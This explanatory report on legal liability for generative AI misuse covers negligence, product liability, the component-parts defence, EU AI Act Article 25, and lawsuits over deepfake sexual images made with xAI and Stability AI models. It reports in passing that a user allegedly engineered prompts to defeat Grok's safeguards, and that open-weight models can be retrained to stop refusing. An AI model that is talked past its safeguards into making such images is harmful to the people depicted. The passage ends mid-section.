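# Who is liable when generative AI is misused: component suppliers, app makers, subsidiaries and parent companies

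## The companies behind a generative AI product and how the law divides liability

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video on request. Some people use them to hurt others, for example by faking nude pictures of a classmate or cloning a relative's voice for a fraud. The victim can sue the wrongdoer, but several companies usually helped supply the tool. One trained the model, another built it into an app, a third rented out the computers, and a parent company may own more than one of them. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, mainly determines which of them owes the victim money. The question is hardest for *misuse*, meaning a user's deliberate use of an AI product to harm someone, because the companies' products then harm the victim only through someone else's wrongdoing.

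A victim of generative AI misuse may know the name of an app but not whose model it runs on. A pending American lawsuit shows how a case can come to include several defendants. In March 2026 three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images that a young man had made from photographs of them. WPLN's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* reported that he had used neither xAI's chatbot Grok nor X, the social network xAI also owned. The plaintiffs alleged that he used a separate app running on xAI's model. In July they added Stability AI, a second model developer, and alleged that the app on his phone relied on Stability AI's image tools, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026).

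### The chain from computing provider to user

| Layer | What it does | What it controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing provider | Rents out the chips and data centres that train or run models | Whether a customer keeps its service; it seldom sees individual requests |
| Model developer | Trains the model and offers it through paid access or as a download | Training data, built-in refusals, licence terms, and filters on each request if the model stays on its servers |
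| Adapter | Retrains ("fine-tunes") the model for a narrower purpose | Whether the developer's safeguards survive the retraining |
| App maker (integrator) | Builds the model into a finished product | Features, instructions to the model, user accounts, age checks, advertising |
| Distributor | Lists or sells the app, as an app store does | Whether the public can get the app |
| User | Makes the request | The purpose, and where the output goes |

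Real supply chains can skip, merge or add layers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) also counts data providers and hosting services, and *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (Chambers, 2026) adds brokers. The word "deployer" can be confusing because the EU's AI Act uses it for whoever puts a finished system to use, while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the businesses between developer and user. This report calls those businesses "app makers" to avoid the ambiguity.

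The party that knows about a risk is rarely the one that can control it. According to Reed and colleagues, developers understand their model's limits and known failures but not how customers will use it. The businesses between developers and users are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they shape the product for the setting where the harm happens. Users know their own plans best. Commercial secrecy prevents much of this knowledge from being shared. Some risks also arise only when two companies' technologies interact, so neither company could have found them alone.

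How a developer releases a model affects how much control it keeps over the model's use. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect customers' requests, block some of them and cut off a customer. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can run a copy. Users can then remove restrictions far more easily, and the developer generally can't see their requests, as Michigan Public noted of Stability AI's models. In Lieff Cabraser's *LCHB files class action obo minor victims* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that xAI licensed its model to outside apps but processed those apps' requests on its own servers. If they can prove this, xAI could hardly argue that it had no way to monitor them.

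### Corporate groups, and a hypothetical case

One corporate group may own several layers. The business that trained Grok also ran the Grok chatbot and owned X, where people posted the chatbot's output. It merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI. When one company trains the model and runs the app, there is less liability to divide. A Wyoming plaintiff who joined the suit in July alleges that her stepfather used Grok itself to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her from a single childhood photograph. In her claim, the model developer and the app maker are therefore the same defendant.

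More often a group splits its businesses among separate companies. A *subsidiary* is a company that another company, its *parent*, owns or controls, and two subsidiaries of one parent are *sister companies*. Each is a separate legal person with its own property, contracts and debts. Ordinarily, then, a parent risks only what it has put into a subsidiary, and the sister companies risk nothing. Courts occasionally disregard this separation, which is called piercing the corporate veil.

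In a simple case, a parent company owns a model company, which trains an image model and licenses it to a small app maker in which the group holds no shares. A user of the app uploads a photograph of a real person, makes a fake nude image and sends it to others. The victim has never dealt with any of these companies or accepted their terms of service, so no contract limits what the victim can claim. Under the licence, the model might stay on the model company's servers, or the app maker might receive a copy.

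### What the victim would have to prove

The most general claim is *negligence*. Under English law, as summarised in Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the victim must show that a company owed a duty of care, failed to meet the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. A victim suing the model company would argue that it knew people use image models to undress people in photographs, and that it failed to add a filter that a reasonable developer would have added. A company that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence, however badly the user behaved.

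In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. It fits the hypothetical awkwardly, because American courts readily recognise a duty to avoid physical injury but recognise a duty to avoid purely emotional or economic harm only in narrow circumstances. A fake nude causes humiliation and distress, and perhaps a lost job, but no physical injury. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty for cases in which the model itself behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, such as an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. The victim of a fake nude would have to persuade a court to extend this wider duty to a model that does what a malicious user tells it to do.

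*Strict product liability* makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took every reasonable precaution, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Victims face two obstacles. Ramakrishnan reports that no American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that strict liability in English law covers only death, personal injury and damage to private property, and probably matters for AI only where the AI is part of a physical product such as a household appliance. That would exclude most cases like the hypothetical.

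Strict liability still requires a defect, and the relevant kind here is a *design defect*, a danger in the product's design that every copy shares, rather than a fault in one unit. American courts commonly test for a design defect by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, or whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

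The claim against Stability AI illustrates the alternative design argument. In 2022 the company said it had filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Some users complained of censorship. Researchers later found that a more recent model produced a higher share of sexual content than version 2 had, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. The plaintiffs' lawyer told NPR that the company knew how to prevent the harm and gave up the safeguard for profit. Stability AI says that safety is a top priority and that it has robust safeguards. Version 2 helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that a safer design was feasible. Its unpopularity helps the defence a little, because courts consider how much less useful a safer design would be, though users may have disliked version 2 for other reasons.

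The victim must then prove causation, where the user's crime matters most. The victim has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the company's conduct, and that nothing afterwards broke the causal chain. A later act that contributes to the harm is an *intervening cause*. BARBRI's *Intervening vs superseding cause MBE* explains that such an act becomes a *superseding cause*, and frees the earlier party from liability, if it is so unexpected or extraordinary that the law treats it as the real cause, and that unforeseeable crimes are more likely to qualify. Casemine's *The Doctrine of Supervening Cause* collects rulings from Alabama, Ohio and Indiana that make foreseeability the test.

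Under that test, the user's crime is a weak defence for companies that make image tools today. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Given those figures, a company would struggle to convince an American jury that it could not have foreseen someone using its tool to make a fake nude.

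English law looks more favourable to developers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a non-binding statement in 2026, which Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes at length. The panel considers a developer unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous", or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general the model's purposes, the more extreme the facts must be. A developer could also be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it releases a model without suitable safeguards when it knows what harm the model can do, but the panel expects such cases to be rare, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*. In the hypothetical, the app maker, which advertises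 its app for undressing photographs, would be far more exposed to liability than the developer of the general image model beneath it.

### How the companies split the bill

If a court finds the model company, the app maker and the user all liable, the rules that decide who pays can matter more to the victim than the finding of liability.

Under *joint and several liability*, each of them is liable to the victim for the whole loss. The victim can collect everything from the model company and leave it to pursue the other two. Product liability traditionally works this way along the whole chain of sale. Wang and colleagues describe a court holding every seller liable to the injured person and leaving the sellers to settle afterwards who ultimately pays. Wang and colleagues expect this step to be slow and expensive with AI, because once someone has fine-tuned a model or built it into an app,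 nobody can cleanly separate the parts.

Under *several liability*, each party at fault owes only its own share of the damages. If the jury puts most of the fault on the user, the victim collects a small part from the model company and must seek the rest from the user. How much the victim recovers therefore depends on how jurors divide the fault, and an experiment with mock jurors, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), suggests that this division can depend on whether they are allowed to blame the AI system itself. Many participants did blame it, and when the researchers removed that option, the blame often shifted to the victim, the user or both. Real courts do not offer the option, because an AI system is not a legal person and owns nothing. Fault assigned to the victim typically reduces the award, and under several liability, fault assigned to a user who cannot pay has nearly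 the same effect. The study concludes that there may be a case for a narrow rule of joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Mock jurors have nothing at stake, so the size of the effect in real trials is uncertain.

*Contribution* lets a company that has paid more than its share recover the excess from the others. If the model company has paid the victim in full, it can sue the app maker for its share. The Taskforce's statement gives an English example in which a hospital trust compensates a patient for a fault in a diagnostic tool, then seeks contribution from the tool's developer under a 1978 Act.

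*Indemnity* usually arises by contract and usually shifts the entire loss. The licence might require the app maker to reimburse the model company for every claim arising from the app. The victim can still sue the model company, because the victim did not sign the licence. The model company can then recover only as much as the app maker is able to pay.

A defendant with too few reachable assets to pay a judgment is *judgment-proof*. In the hypothetical, the user is probably judgment-proof, and the small app maker may be too if it rents its servers and carries no insurance. Compulsory insurance is one remedy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) compares it to the insurance drivers must buy, which guarantees victims some minimum protection. Without such insurance, a rule that makes only the app maker liable may leave the victim with a judgment they cannot collect.

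### What liability is for

Tort law has two main aims, and an article in Lawfare describes both for frontier AI. One is *compensation*, which injured people can sue for. The other is *deterrence*, because the prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to adopt safer practices. The two aims can favor different defendants. Compensation requires someone with enough money to pay, while deterrence works best when the company that pays could have prevented or reduced the harm at a reasonable cost. Holding a rich parent company liable for an app it knew nothing about would serve compensation well but might do little for deterrence, unless the threat of liability led the parent to find out about the app.

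Economists say deterrence should keep the combined cost of harm and precautions low. A filter is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost, including the legitimate uses it blocks. Liability should therefore fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, an idea most closely associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi.

In a sense, that party is always the user, who can simply choose not to misuse the product. But users who are anonymous or can't be made to pay damages are hard to deter with lawsuits, so in practice the choice is among the companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that blocking prohibited content is more reliable inside the model than through overlapping safeguards in every product built on it. Ramakrishnan argues that the developer of a general-purpose model can foresee only some of its many possible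 misuses, and that strict liability for all of them would push the developer to withhold useful abilities. Both arguments can be right, since digitally undressing people in photographs is among the easier misuses to foresee.

### The competing views

There are six views on who should bear the loss. Four concern the supply chain. The first would hold app makers and users liable but not component suppliers, relying on the component-parts defence, which generally protects the supplier of a sound part. The second would hold suppliers liable when they participate substantially in building the product. The third would make a tool maker's liability depend on whether it knows of the misuse. The fourth would make every company in the chain liable to the victim for the full loss. The other two views concern ownership: either each company in a group should be liable only for itself, or a parent should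 be liable for its group.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions. The first is which company can prevent misuse cheaply, and whether that is the same company for a hosted model as for a downloaded one. The second is how contracts change the effect of the legal rules. If an indemnity lets the model company pass every loss to the app maker, it may matter less which of them is liable first, provided the app maker can pay. The Tennessee plaintiffs allege that xAI licensed its technology to outside developers, some of them overseas, in a way that let it distance itself from liability, according to SFist's *Teens sue xAI, allege Grok powered third-party apps to create sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The third is whether liability leads parents and suppliers to spend more on safety and supervise their subsidiaries and customers more closely, or to move the risky business into a company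 with few assets to lose.

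## The view that app makers and users should answer, not component suppliers

American product liability law has long been more lenient toward the maker of a part than toward the maker of the finished product. Under the *component-parts defence*, a company that sells a sound part is generally not liable when another company builds it into something dangerous. People who oppose holding model developers liable argue that a general-purpose model is such a part, because the developer sells an ability with thousands of uses, the app maker chooses which of them to offer the public, and the user chooses to hurt someone.

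Lawyers usually take the rule from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a work of the late 1990s by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. A Restatement condenses court decisions into rules and binds nobody until a state's courts adopt it. Under section 5, the supplier of a part is liable for harm done by the finished product in two situations:

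- The part is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

A supplier that helped with the design is therefore still not liable if the finished product was not defective, or if something else caused the harm. A part can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings, according to a decision quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, which reproduces California's standard jury instruction and the rulings behind it.

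### How courts apply the defence

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corp* (2001), a case about a factory press that crushed the hand of McArthur Davis, who worked on a line stamping out microwave oven parts. The press came with a light curtain, an infrared beam that shuts the line down when anything breaks it. But another company had laid out the line to the factory owner's specifications and put a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the beam switched off. Davis's own expert accepted that he was criticising the line and not the press by itself.

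The Tennessee judges found that every court that had considered the question had recognised the defence, and they summarised those courts' reasons. Without the defence, suppliers would have to hire experts in each customer's line of business to check the customer's designs. One court they quoted thought that giving injured people "an additional pocket" to collect from did not justify the expense and the lost innovation.

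California's leading case goes further than section 5. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of an aircraft carrier from 1965 to 1967, and died decades later of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued the companies that had sold valves and pumps for the ship at least 20 years before he boarded it. The dust he breathed came from insulation and replacement gaskets that other companies had made and the Navy had chosen. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that the valve and pump makers were not liable to the family, in strict liability or negligence, even if they could have foreseen that sailors would use asbestos with their products. The court said a rule based on foreseeability alone would require match manufacturers to warn about the dangers of igniting dynamite.

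The court left two exceptions that matter for AI. A company is liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm. The court's example was an earlier case about power tools that could only grind metal and produced toxic dust whenever anyone used them. A company is also liable if it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of products. The example here was *DeLeon*, a 1983 case about a shaker bin that a manufacturer had built for a particular spot in a factory. A worker cleaning the bin caught her arm in the factory's rotating shaft overhead. The bin's designer had visited the site but never noticed the shaft. An appeal court let the claim against the manufacturer go ahead because a jury might find that the manufacturer shared responsibility for putting the bin there.

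Four years later, in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), the California Supreme Court dealt with a supplier whose material was itself the danger. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, the country's largest maker of asbestos products. William Webb, a warehouseman, handled Johns-Manville's pipes and developed the same cancer as O'Neil. Special Electric argued that it had no need to warn a buyer that knew more about asbestos than almost anyone. The court agreed that a supplier may leave warnings to an expert buyer, but only if it actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to pass them on. It rejected Special Electric's defence because it found no evidence that the company had relied on Johns-Manville in this way, or that Johns-Manville knew how much worse crocidolite was than other asbestos. One Special Electric salesman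 had told customers it was safer. The court let stand a jury verdict that put 18 percent of the fault on Special Electric and 49 percent on Johns-Manville.

The *Webb* opinion also describes a version of the defence for bulk materials, from a case about silicone in breast implants. The silicone supplier had no duty to warn patients, although it knew how the implant maker was using its material. Four conditions had to hold: the material was not inherently dangerous, the supplier sold it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, manufacturing changed it substantially, and the supplier played a limited part in creating the finished product. A model developer would often fail the third condition, because an app that passes users' requests to a model with a page of instructions attached does not change the model. A company that retrains the model heavily before selling access to it has more plausibly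 made something new, which gives the original developer a better defence.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result from *O'Neil* in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), where the defendants had sold the Navy turbines, pumps and blowers, often as bare metal, and the Navy had added the asbestos that the equipment needed to work. By contrast, nothing showed that the valves and pumps in *O'Neil* needed asbestos, so the California court had given no opinion on products that cannot work without a dangerous part. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn about a part it did not supply if its product requires the part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to think users will realise the danger. Like the California court, the majority refused to impose a duty to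 warn based on foreseeability alone. The ruling covers only maritime law, where courts traditionally take special care of sailors.

*DeVries* supports duties for app makers, because the manufacturers who lost were in a similar position. They sold a product that needed someone else's dangerous part. The majority thought such a company was often better placed to warn than the part's maker, who may know only that the part could go into many products. An app that undresses people in photographs is useless without an image model, though the model works without the app, and the app's maker knows exactly what the combination does. The analogy is imperfect because *DeVries* concerns warnings to people who don't know of a danger. Someone who sets out to make a fake nude knows what will happen, and the person in danger is the victim, who never sees the app and could not act on a warning.

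None of these cases involved a deliberate wrongdoer, and they don't settle how courts would treat a model. The law professor Fischer (2002) wrote that decisions on component suppliers often appear confused and contradictory on the surface. Much depends on which object in the earlier cases a court thinks a model resembles.

### Is a missing safeguard a defect in the model?

Developers can point to an older furnace case that the Tennessee Supreme Court quoted with approval. A foundry installed a furnace with an open pit around it, and a worker fell in. The judge held that the furnace heated and stored metal as it should, and was not defective merely because it failed to protect the worker from a pit the foundry had created. A developer would argue that an image model likewise works as it should when it draws what a customer asks for, and that the app maker created the danger by offering to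 undress strangers in images. Under the Restatement's comments, a basic raw material such as sand or gravel cannot have a defective design.

A model differs from a raw material like sand because its developer chose the training data and decided which requests it would refuse. In *Webb* the California Supreme Court described a design defect as the absence of "a critical feature needed to ensure safe use", and a filter against sexual images of real people could be such a feature. If a court agrees, the developer loses the component-supplier defence whether or not it took part in building the app. The plaintiffs suing Stability AI have an argument of this kind because the company once released a version of its model trained on filtered data.

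The source of the harm also counts against the developer. The valves in *O'Neil* released no asbestos, whereas the model itself generates the fake nude. On that comparison, the developer looks like the asbestos company, and the app maker, whose product needs a dangerous part from elsewhere, looks like the equipment makers in *DeVries*. Even the three dissenting judges in *DeVries*, who wanted to protect the equipment makers, took it as agreed that the asbestos supplier had to warn about the asbestos.

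A court could sort the cases by testing the model without the app. If the model turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a nude on a plain request, it was already dangerous when the developer supplied it. If it refuses, and produces the image only after the app maker has retrained it to stop refusing or paired it with other software, the app maker created the danger, much as the foundry created the pit. The court would still have to decide how easy a safeguard can be to remove and still count as one. The component cases give little help with that because they concern physical guards and warning labels, not safeguards that a customer can remove with a few hours of training.

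The developer's best remaining argument is that nobody can specify the right safeguard without knowing how the model will be used. A company that makes anatomical illustrations for medical students needs a model that draws naked bodies, while a colouring-book company doesn't. A developer that blocks everything any customer might abuse will ruin the model for the medical publisher. The argument is good for nudity in general but weaker for undressing a person in an uploaded photograph, because few apps need that ability. It is strongest for misuse that looks just like lawful use. A request to read a script aloud in a given voice may come from an actor who has lost her own voice or from a fraudster imitating someone's daughter, and the model receives much the same request from both. The missing safeguard is a check on who the customer is and whose voice it is, which the app maker is better placed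 to carry out.

### What counts as taking part in the integration

If the model is sound, the developer is liable only by the second route, which depends on what "substantially participates" means. A comment to section 5 gives examples of what does and does not qualify, all from physical manufacturing. The table applies them to common dealings between a model developer and an app maker.

| What the developer does | Closest rule or case | Does it count as taking part? |
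| --- | --- | --- |
| Offers every customer the same model on standard terms | The basic rule in section 5 | No |
| Answers an app maker's technical questions | Comment: technical services or advice are not enough alone | No, if it does nothing more |
| Builds a version to the app maker's specification | Comment: designing to a buyer's specifications is not enough alone | Probably not |
| Helps the app maker decide which model suits the app | Comment: a substantial role in choosing the part | Yes, if the role is substantial |
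| Designs a version to work specifically in that app, or helps redesign the app around the model | Comment: designing a part for the product, or helping to modify the product; *DeLeon* | Probably |
| Runs the model on its own servers and processes every request | None | Unsettled |

The third and fifth rows are similar, and most fine-tuning falls somewhere between them. They differ in who made the design decisions. Many developers offer an automatic service that adjusts a model using examples the customer uploads. A developer that does only this is following the buyer's specification. If the developer's own engineers choose the examples, test the result inside the app and advise on the app's features, they are helping to design the product. A custom contract proves little by itself, since it may record only a discount, but it matters if it commits the developer to that sort of work.

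In *DeLeon*, the bin's designer had not known about the shaft, but his ignorance did not get the claim dismissed. By analogy, a developer that gets involved by tailoring an image model to an app, but never looks at how the app is advertised, could not safely rely on its ignorance of what the app was for.

The rule can therefore discourage developers from helping app makers design better safeguards, because a developer that sends engineers to help may lose a defence it would keep by staying away from its customers' products. Section 5 reduces this problem, because participation leads to liability only when the integration makes the product defective, and good safety work makes that less likely. A cautious company lawyer might still advise against getting involved.

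Hosting fits none of the comment's examples. Read literally, section 5 favours the developer, because running a model for an app looks like a technical service, and controlling a product's daily operation is different from helping to design it. But the reasons behind the rule weigh against the developer. According to the comments, liability would be unfair because the supplier would have to scrutinise a product it had no role in developing. A developer that hosts its model doesn't have to go looking for anything, because the requests arrive on its own machines.

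### The case for putting duties on the app maker

The component cases rest mainly on an argument about information. A company that sells one part to ten thousand customers would need to study ten thousand products to know the risks in each, and this could cost more than it earns from the part. Each customer needs to understand only its own product, which it already knows. With AI, the app maker knows much more than the model developer about how the app is used. It knows whether children use the app, what the advertisements promise and what users complain about, and it can remove the upload button. The model developer can see requests if it hosts the model, but would have to guess at the rest.

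Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent in *DeVries* adds an argument about incentives. The maker of a product is generally the *least-cost avoider*, or cheapest cost avoider, of its risks. If other companies must share the duty to warn and its costs, the maker has less reason to take care. Sharing the duty also makes consumers of safe products pay for dangerous ones, because companies that sell nothing dangerous must spend money studying other companies' products. Gorsuch also thought a single clear rule would be fairer, because companies would know their duties in advance and injured people would know whom to sue.

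The argument supports holding app makers fully responsible for whatever they add, such as an undressing button or an advertisement for one. It doesn't show that developers should escape responsibility for what their models do unaided. On Gorsuch's reasoning, whoever makes the dangerous thing should bear its whole cost, and the developer is the maker when the danger lies in the model.

Gorsuch also noted that the sailors' widows had sued the makers of pumps and turbines because the asbestos companies had gone bankrupt and the Navy was probably immune. He objected that tort law should match liability to responsibility and not serve as social insurance. Victims of AI misuse will often have the same motive for suing a developer, since a small app maker may have no money. Supporters of app-maker liability must either accept that some victims will go uncompensated or require app makers to carry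 insurance.

Part of the argument assumes that the app maker is competent. Suppliers have escaped liability most easily when they sold to expert buyers, and someone who launches an image app from a bedroom lacks the expertise of a buyer like Johns-Manville. The California Supreme Court used three factors to judge whether a supplier could reasonably rely on its buyer to warn users: how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to do its part, and whether the supplier could reach the users itself. These factors apply well to safeguards too. The court noted that a buyer may have a motive to withhold warnings that would make its product less attractive. The maker of an undressing app has a similar motive to leave out a filter that would block what its customers want. The court also held that a supplier may not ignore known facts suggesting that its buyer will fail to warn. Under this approach,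 a developer that sells a model to a careful bank would be in a very different position from one that sells the same model to an app with "undress" in its name.

### When EU law makes a downstream company the provider

European law has its own way of moving responsibility down the chain. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the *provider*, broadly the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. An app maker that builds such a system on someone else's model is a provider from the start. Article 25 covers companies that would otherwise be mere distributors, importers or users of a finished system. Any of them becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of the following:

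- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, though the companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The third case matters most for general-purpose AI. Suppose a company takes a general chatbot and sells it to employers for ranking job applicants. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, so the company takes on a provider's duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still hand over necessary information and give reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. Article 25 also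 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose model.

Article 25 follows the same reasoning as the component-parts defence, since the company that decides on the risky use takes over the duties. It also corrects a weakness of the American rule, under which a supplier is safest from liability when it stays out of decisions about how its component is used. Under Article 25, the supplier must help even after another company has taken over the provider's role.

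The Act gives only limited support, though, for sparing developers from liability for misuse. Regulators enforce its duties, and Article 25 doesn't decide who pays damages to a victim. Article 25 also applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Photo editing is not one of those areas, so Article 25 would not cover the app in the hypothetical case, although other parts of the Act might. The high-risk duties have also been postponed, and *Regulating AI Agents* gives the new start dates as December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system.

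Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. According to the same article, the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, but the voluntary code of practice for these developers requires extensive measures to prevent it. European lawmakers have thus made app makers responsible for high-risk uses, while they rely on model developers for much of the work of preventing misuse.

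### The case for blaming the user

In July 2026 xAI extended this argument to users by suing one of them. The Reuters report *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) described the suit as one of the first by an AI company against a user for generating explicit material. The defendant, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, had been under arrest since February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he uploaded non-sexual photographs of adults and children to Grok and tried to make sexual deepfakes from them. It wants damages and an order permanently barring him from Grok.

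xAI argues that Grok is an open-ended tool, and that some people will try to abuse any such tool. It says its terms explicitly forbid undressing real people and sexualising children, and that Harwood broke them on purpose. It also alleges that he engineered his prompts to defeat the safeguards, according to Stanciuc's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). xAI is relying on an indemnity clause in its terms of service to make Harwood cover what it loses in lawsuits from his victims, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

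There are good arguments for this position. The user is the only person in the chain who intended the harm. A penalty burdens only the wrongdoer, unlike company precautions, which burden every lawful customer. Criminal law can also deter people who have no money to lose in a civil suit. For 2026, xAI's complaint cites 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation), and at least 244 arrests.

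But those figures amount to only about one known arrest for every 300 reports. The true rate is probably higher, since several reports may concern one person and investigations take months, but it might still not deter a user who weighed the odds. Catching users also depends on help from the company. The Wyoming plaintiff claims that xAI filed a report about her stepfather in February but attached only the original, innocent photograph. According to Techdirt's account of her complaint, xAI then failed to respond when investigators asked for the generated images and for internet address data that would have identified him sooner. If that is true, making users answer for misuse also requires imposing duties on companies.

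The indemnity claim applies only if xAI has losses to recover, so it doesn't show that the victims' own suits should fail. Even if xAI won the claim completely, it could collect only from a man who faces criminal charges and is unlikely to be able to pay for several lawsuits. A developer that supplies outside apps would usually be in a weaker position than xAI, because the user accepted the app maker's terms and may have no contract with the developer.

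xAI also makes an imperfect champion for the argument. Techdirt objects that it is suing a customer for using Grok in a way that Grok allowed, and that Musk had treated the craze for undressing people as a joke, answering "perfect" when Grok put him in a bikini. Other plaintiffs are pressing the opposite case, that the developer should answer for what its users make, and one of those suits is before the High Court in London, Stanciuc notes. A developer that had sold a well-guarded model to a careful app maker could blame the user with more conviction. Nothing prevents a court from holding the user and a company liable together.

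### Would developers stop serving outside apps?

The law professor Eric Goldman fears that holding component suppliers liable would further concentrate an industry he already considers prone to control by a few companies. His blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case in which a judge let a claim against Google as a component supplier go ahead. Goldman read the ruling as suggesting that any developer who lets others build on its model could be strictly liable for whatever harm results. He fears that developers would then offer only their own products and stop letting outsiders build on, extend or customise their models.

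Liability could plausibly lead model developers to stop supplying small apps. A developer may earn very little from a small app, and one lawsuit over it could cost more than thousands of such customers bring in. If the developer can't cheaply tell the dangerous apps from the harmless ones, it may drop them all, including hospital and school apps that never hurt anyone. Suppliers in other industries have left markets for this reason, as some makers of materials for medical implants did in the 1990s.

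Goldman was warning, however, about a broader rule than section 5. He said that he was not enough of a product liability expert to know how much new ground the judge was breaking, and the plaintiff in *Garcia* had alleged that Google did more than make a model available. Under section 5, a developer that sells a sound model on standard terms remains protected, whatever its customers do with it. Its exposure would be much smaller, limited to defective models and products it helped to design. Some withdrawal by developers would also be welcome, because one that refuses to serve undressing apps for fear of having to pay for them is taking the precaution that liability is meant to encourage.

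The comparison with valves and pumps is weaker still when the developer hosts the model. In *O'Neil*, the California Supreme Court declined to hold the manufacturers liable largely because they had no continuing relationship with the companies whose asbestos did the harm, earned nothing from its sale and could not control what the Navy bought. Their involvement had ended two decades before O'Neil boarded his ship. A developer that hosts its model has an ongoing contract with the app maker, usually earns money from each request, and can refuse a request or close the account. Its own computers generate the harmful image. xAI offered its figures for suspended accounts as proof of good conduct, but they also show how much control a host can keep.

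In *Webb*, a 2016 asbestos case, the dissenting judges doubted that suppliers of raw materials were still as cut off from the public as the majority assumed, because information technology might let them learn where their materials went and warn the people at risk. A developer that hosts its own model has far better information than any supplier those judges had in mind.

Even so, a developer that hosts its model may lack the information it needs to stop misuse. xAI could suspend users of its own chatbot because it ran their accounts. When requests come through an outside app, the developer may know only which app sent them, so it can block an image or cut off the whole app but can't ban one customer. Hosting therefore gives the developer good control over misuse that is evident from the request, such as an order to undress a child, but poor control over misuse that depends on facts the request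 doesn't show, such as whether the person in a photograph agreed.

Courts could account for this and still keep the component-parts defence. In *O'Neil* the California Supreme Court decided the negligence claim by weighing factors including how closely the company's conduct was connected to the injury, how far a duty would prevent future harm and how heavy the burden would be. All three weighed against holding the valve makers liable, but each looks different for a company that processed the harmful request a moment before the harm. A court could require such a developer to take reasonable care in running its service, and apply section 5 only to the design of the app.

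The outcome in the hypothetical case could therefore depend on the terms of the licence. If the model company hosts the model, it has a weak claim to be only a supplier of parts, at least for requests that any reasonable filter would catch. If it gave the app maker a copy, it is much more like the valve makers, because it cannot see the requests or stop them. Its liability would then depend mostly on the state of the model when it handed over the copy.

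## The view that suppliers who take part in the product should answer for it

A supplier that helps build the finished product can lose the component-parts defence, and lawyers for victims of AI apps have relied on that exception. The defence exists for suppliers that can't study every customer's product. That reason doesn't apply to a supplier that works closely with one customer, because it knows the product and can press for changes. It may also share in the profits. If it kept the defence, a large company could bring a risky product to market through a small one, take much of the profit and leave the small company to face the lawsuits.

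Megan Garcia sued Google on a theory close to this one after her son's death, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her claim go ahead. Three Tennessee teenagers made a similar claim when they sued xAI in March 2026, and their case, unlike Garcia's, involves misuse.

### Google and Character.AI

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and others. He came to believe he was in love with a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with it. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

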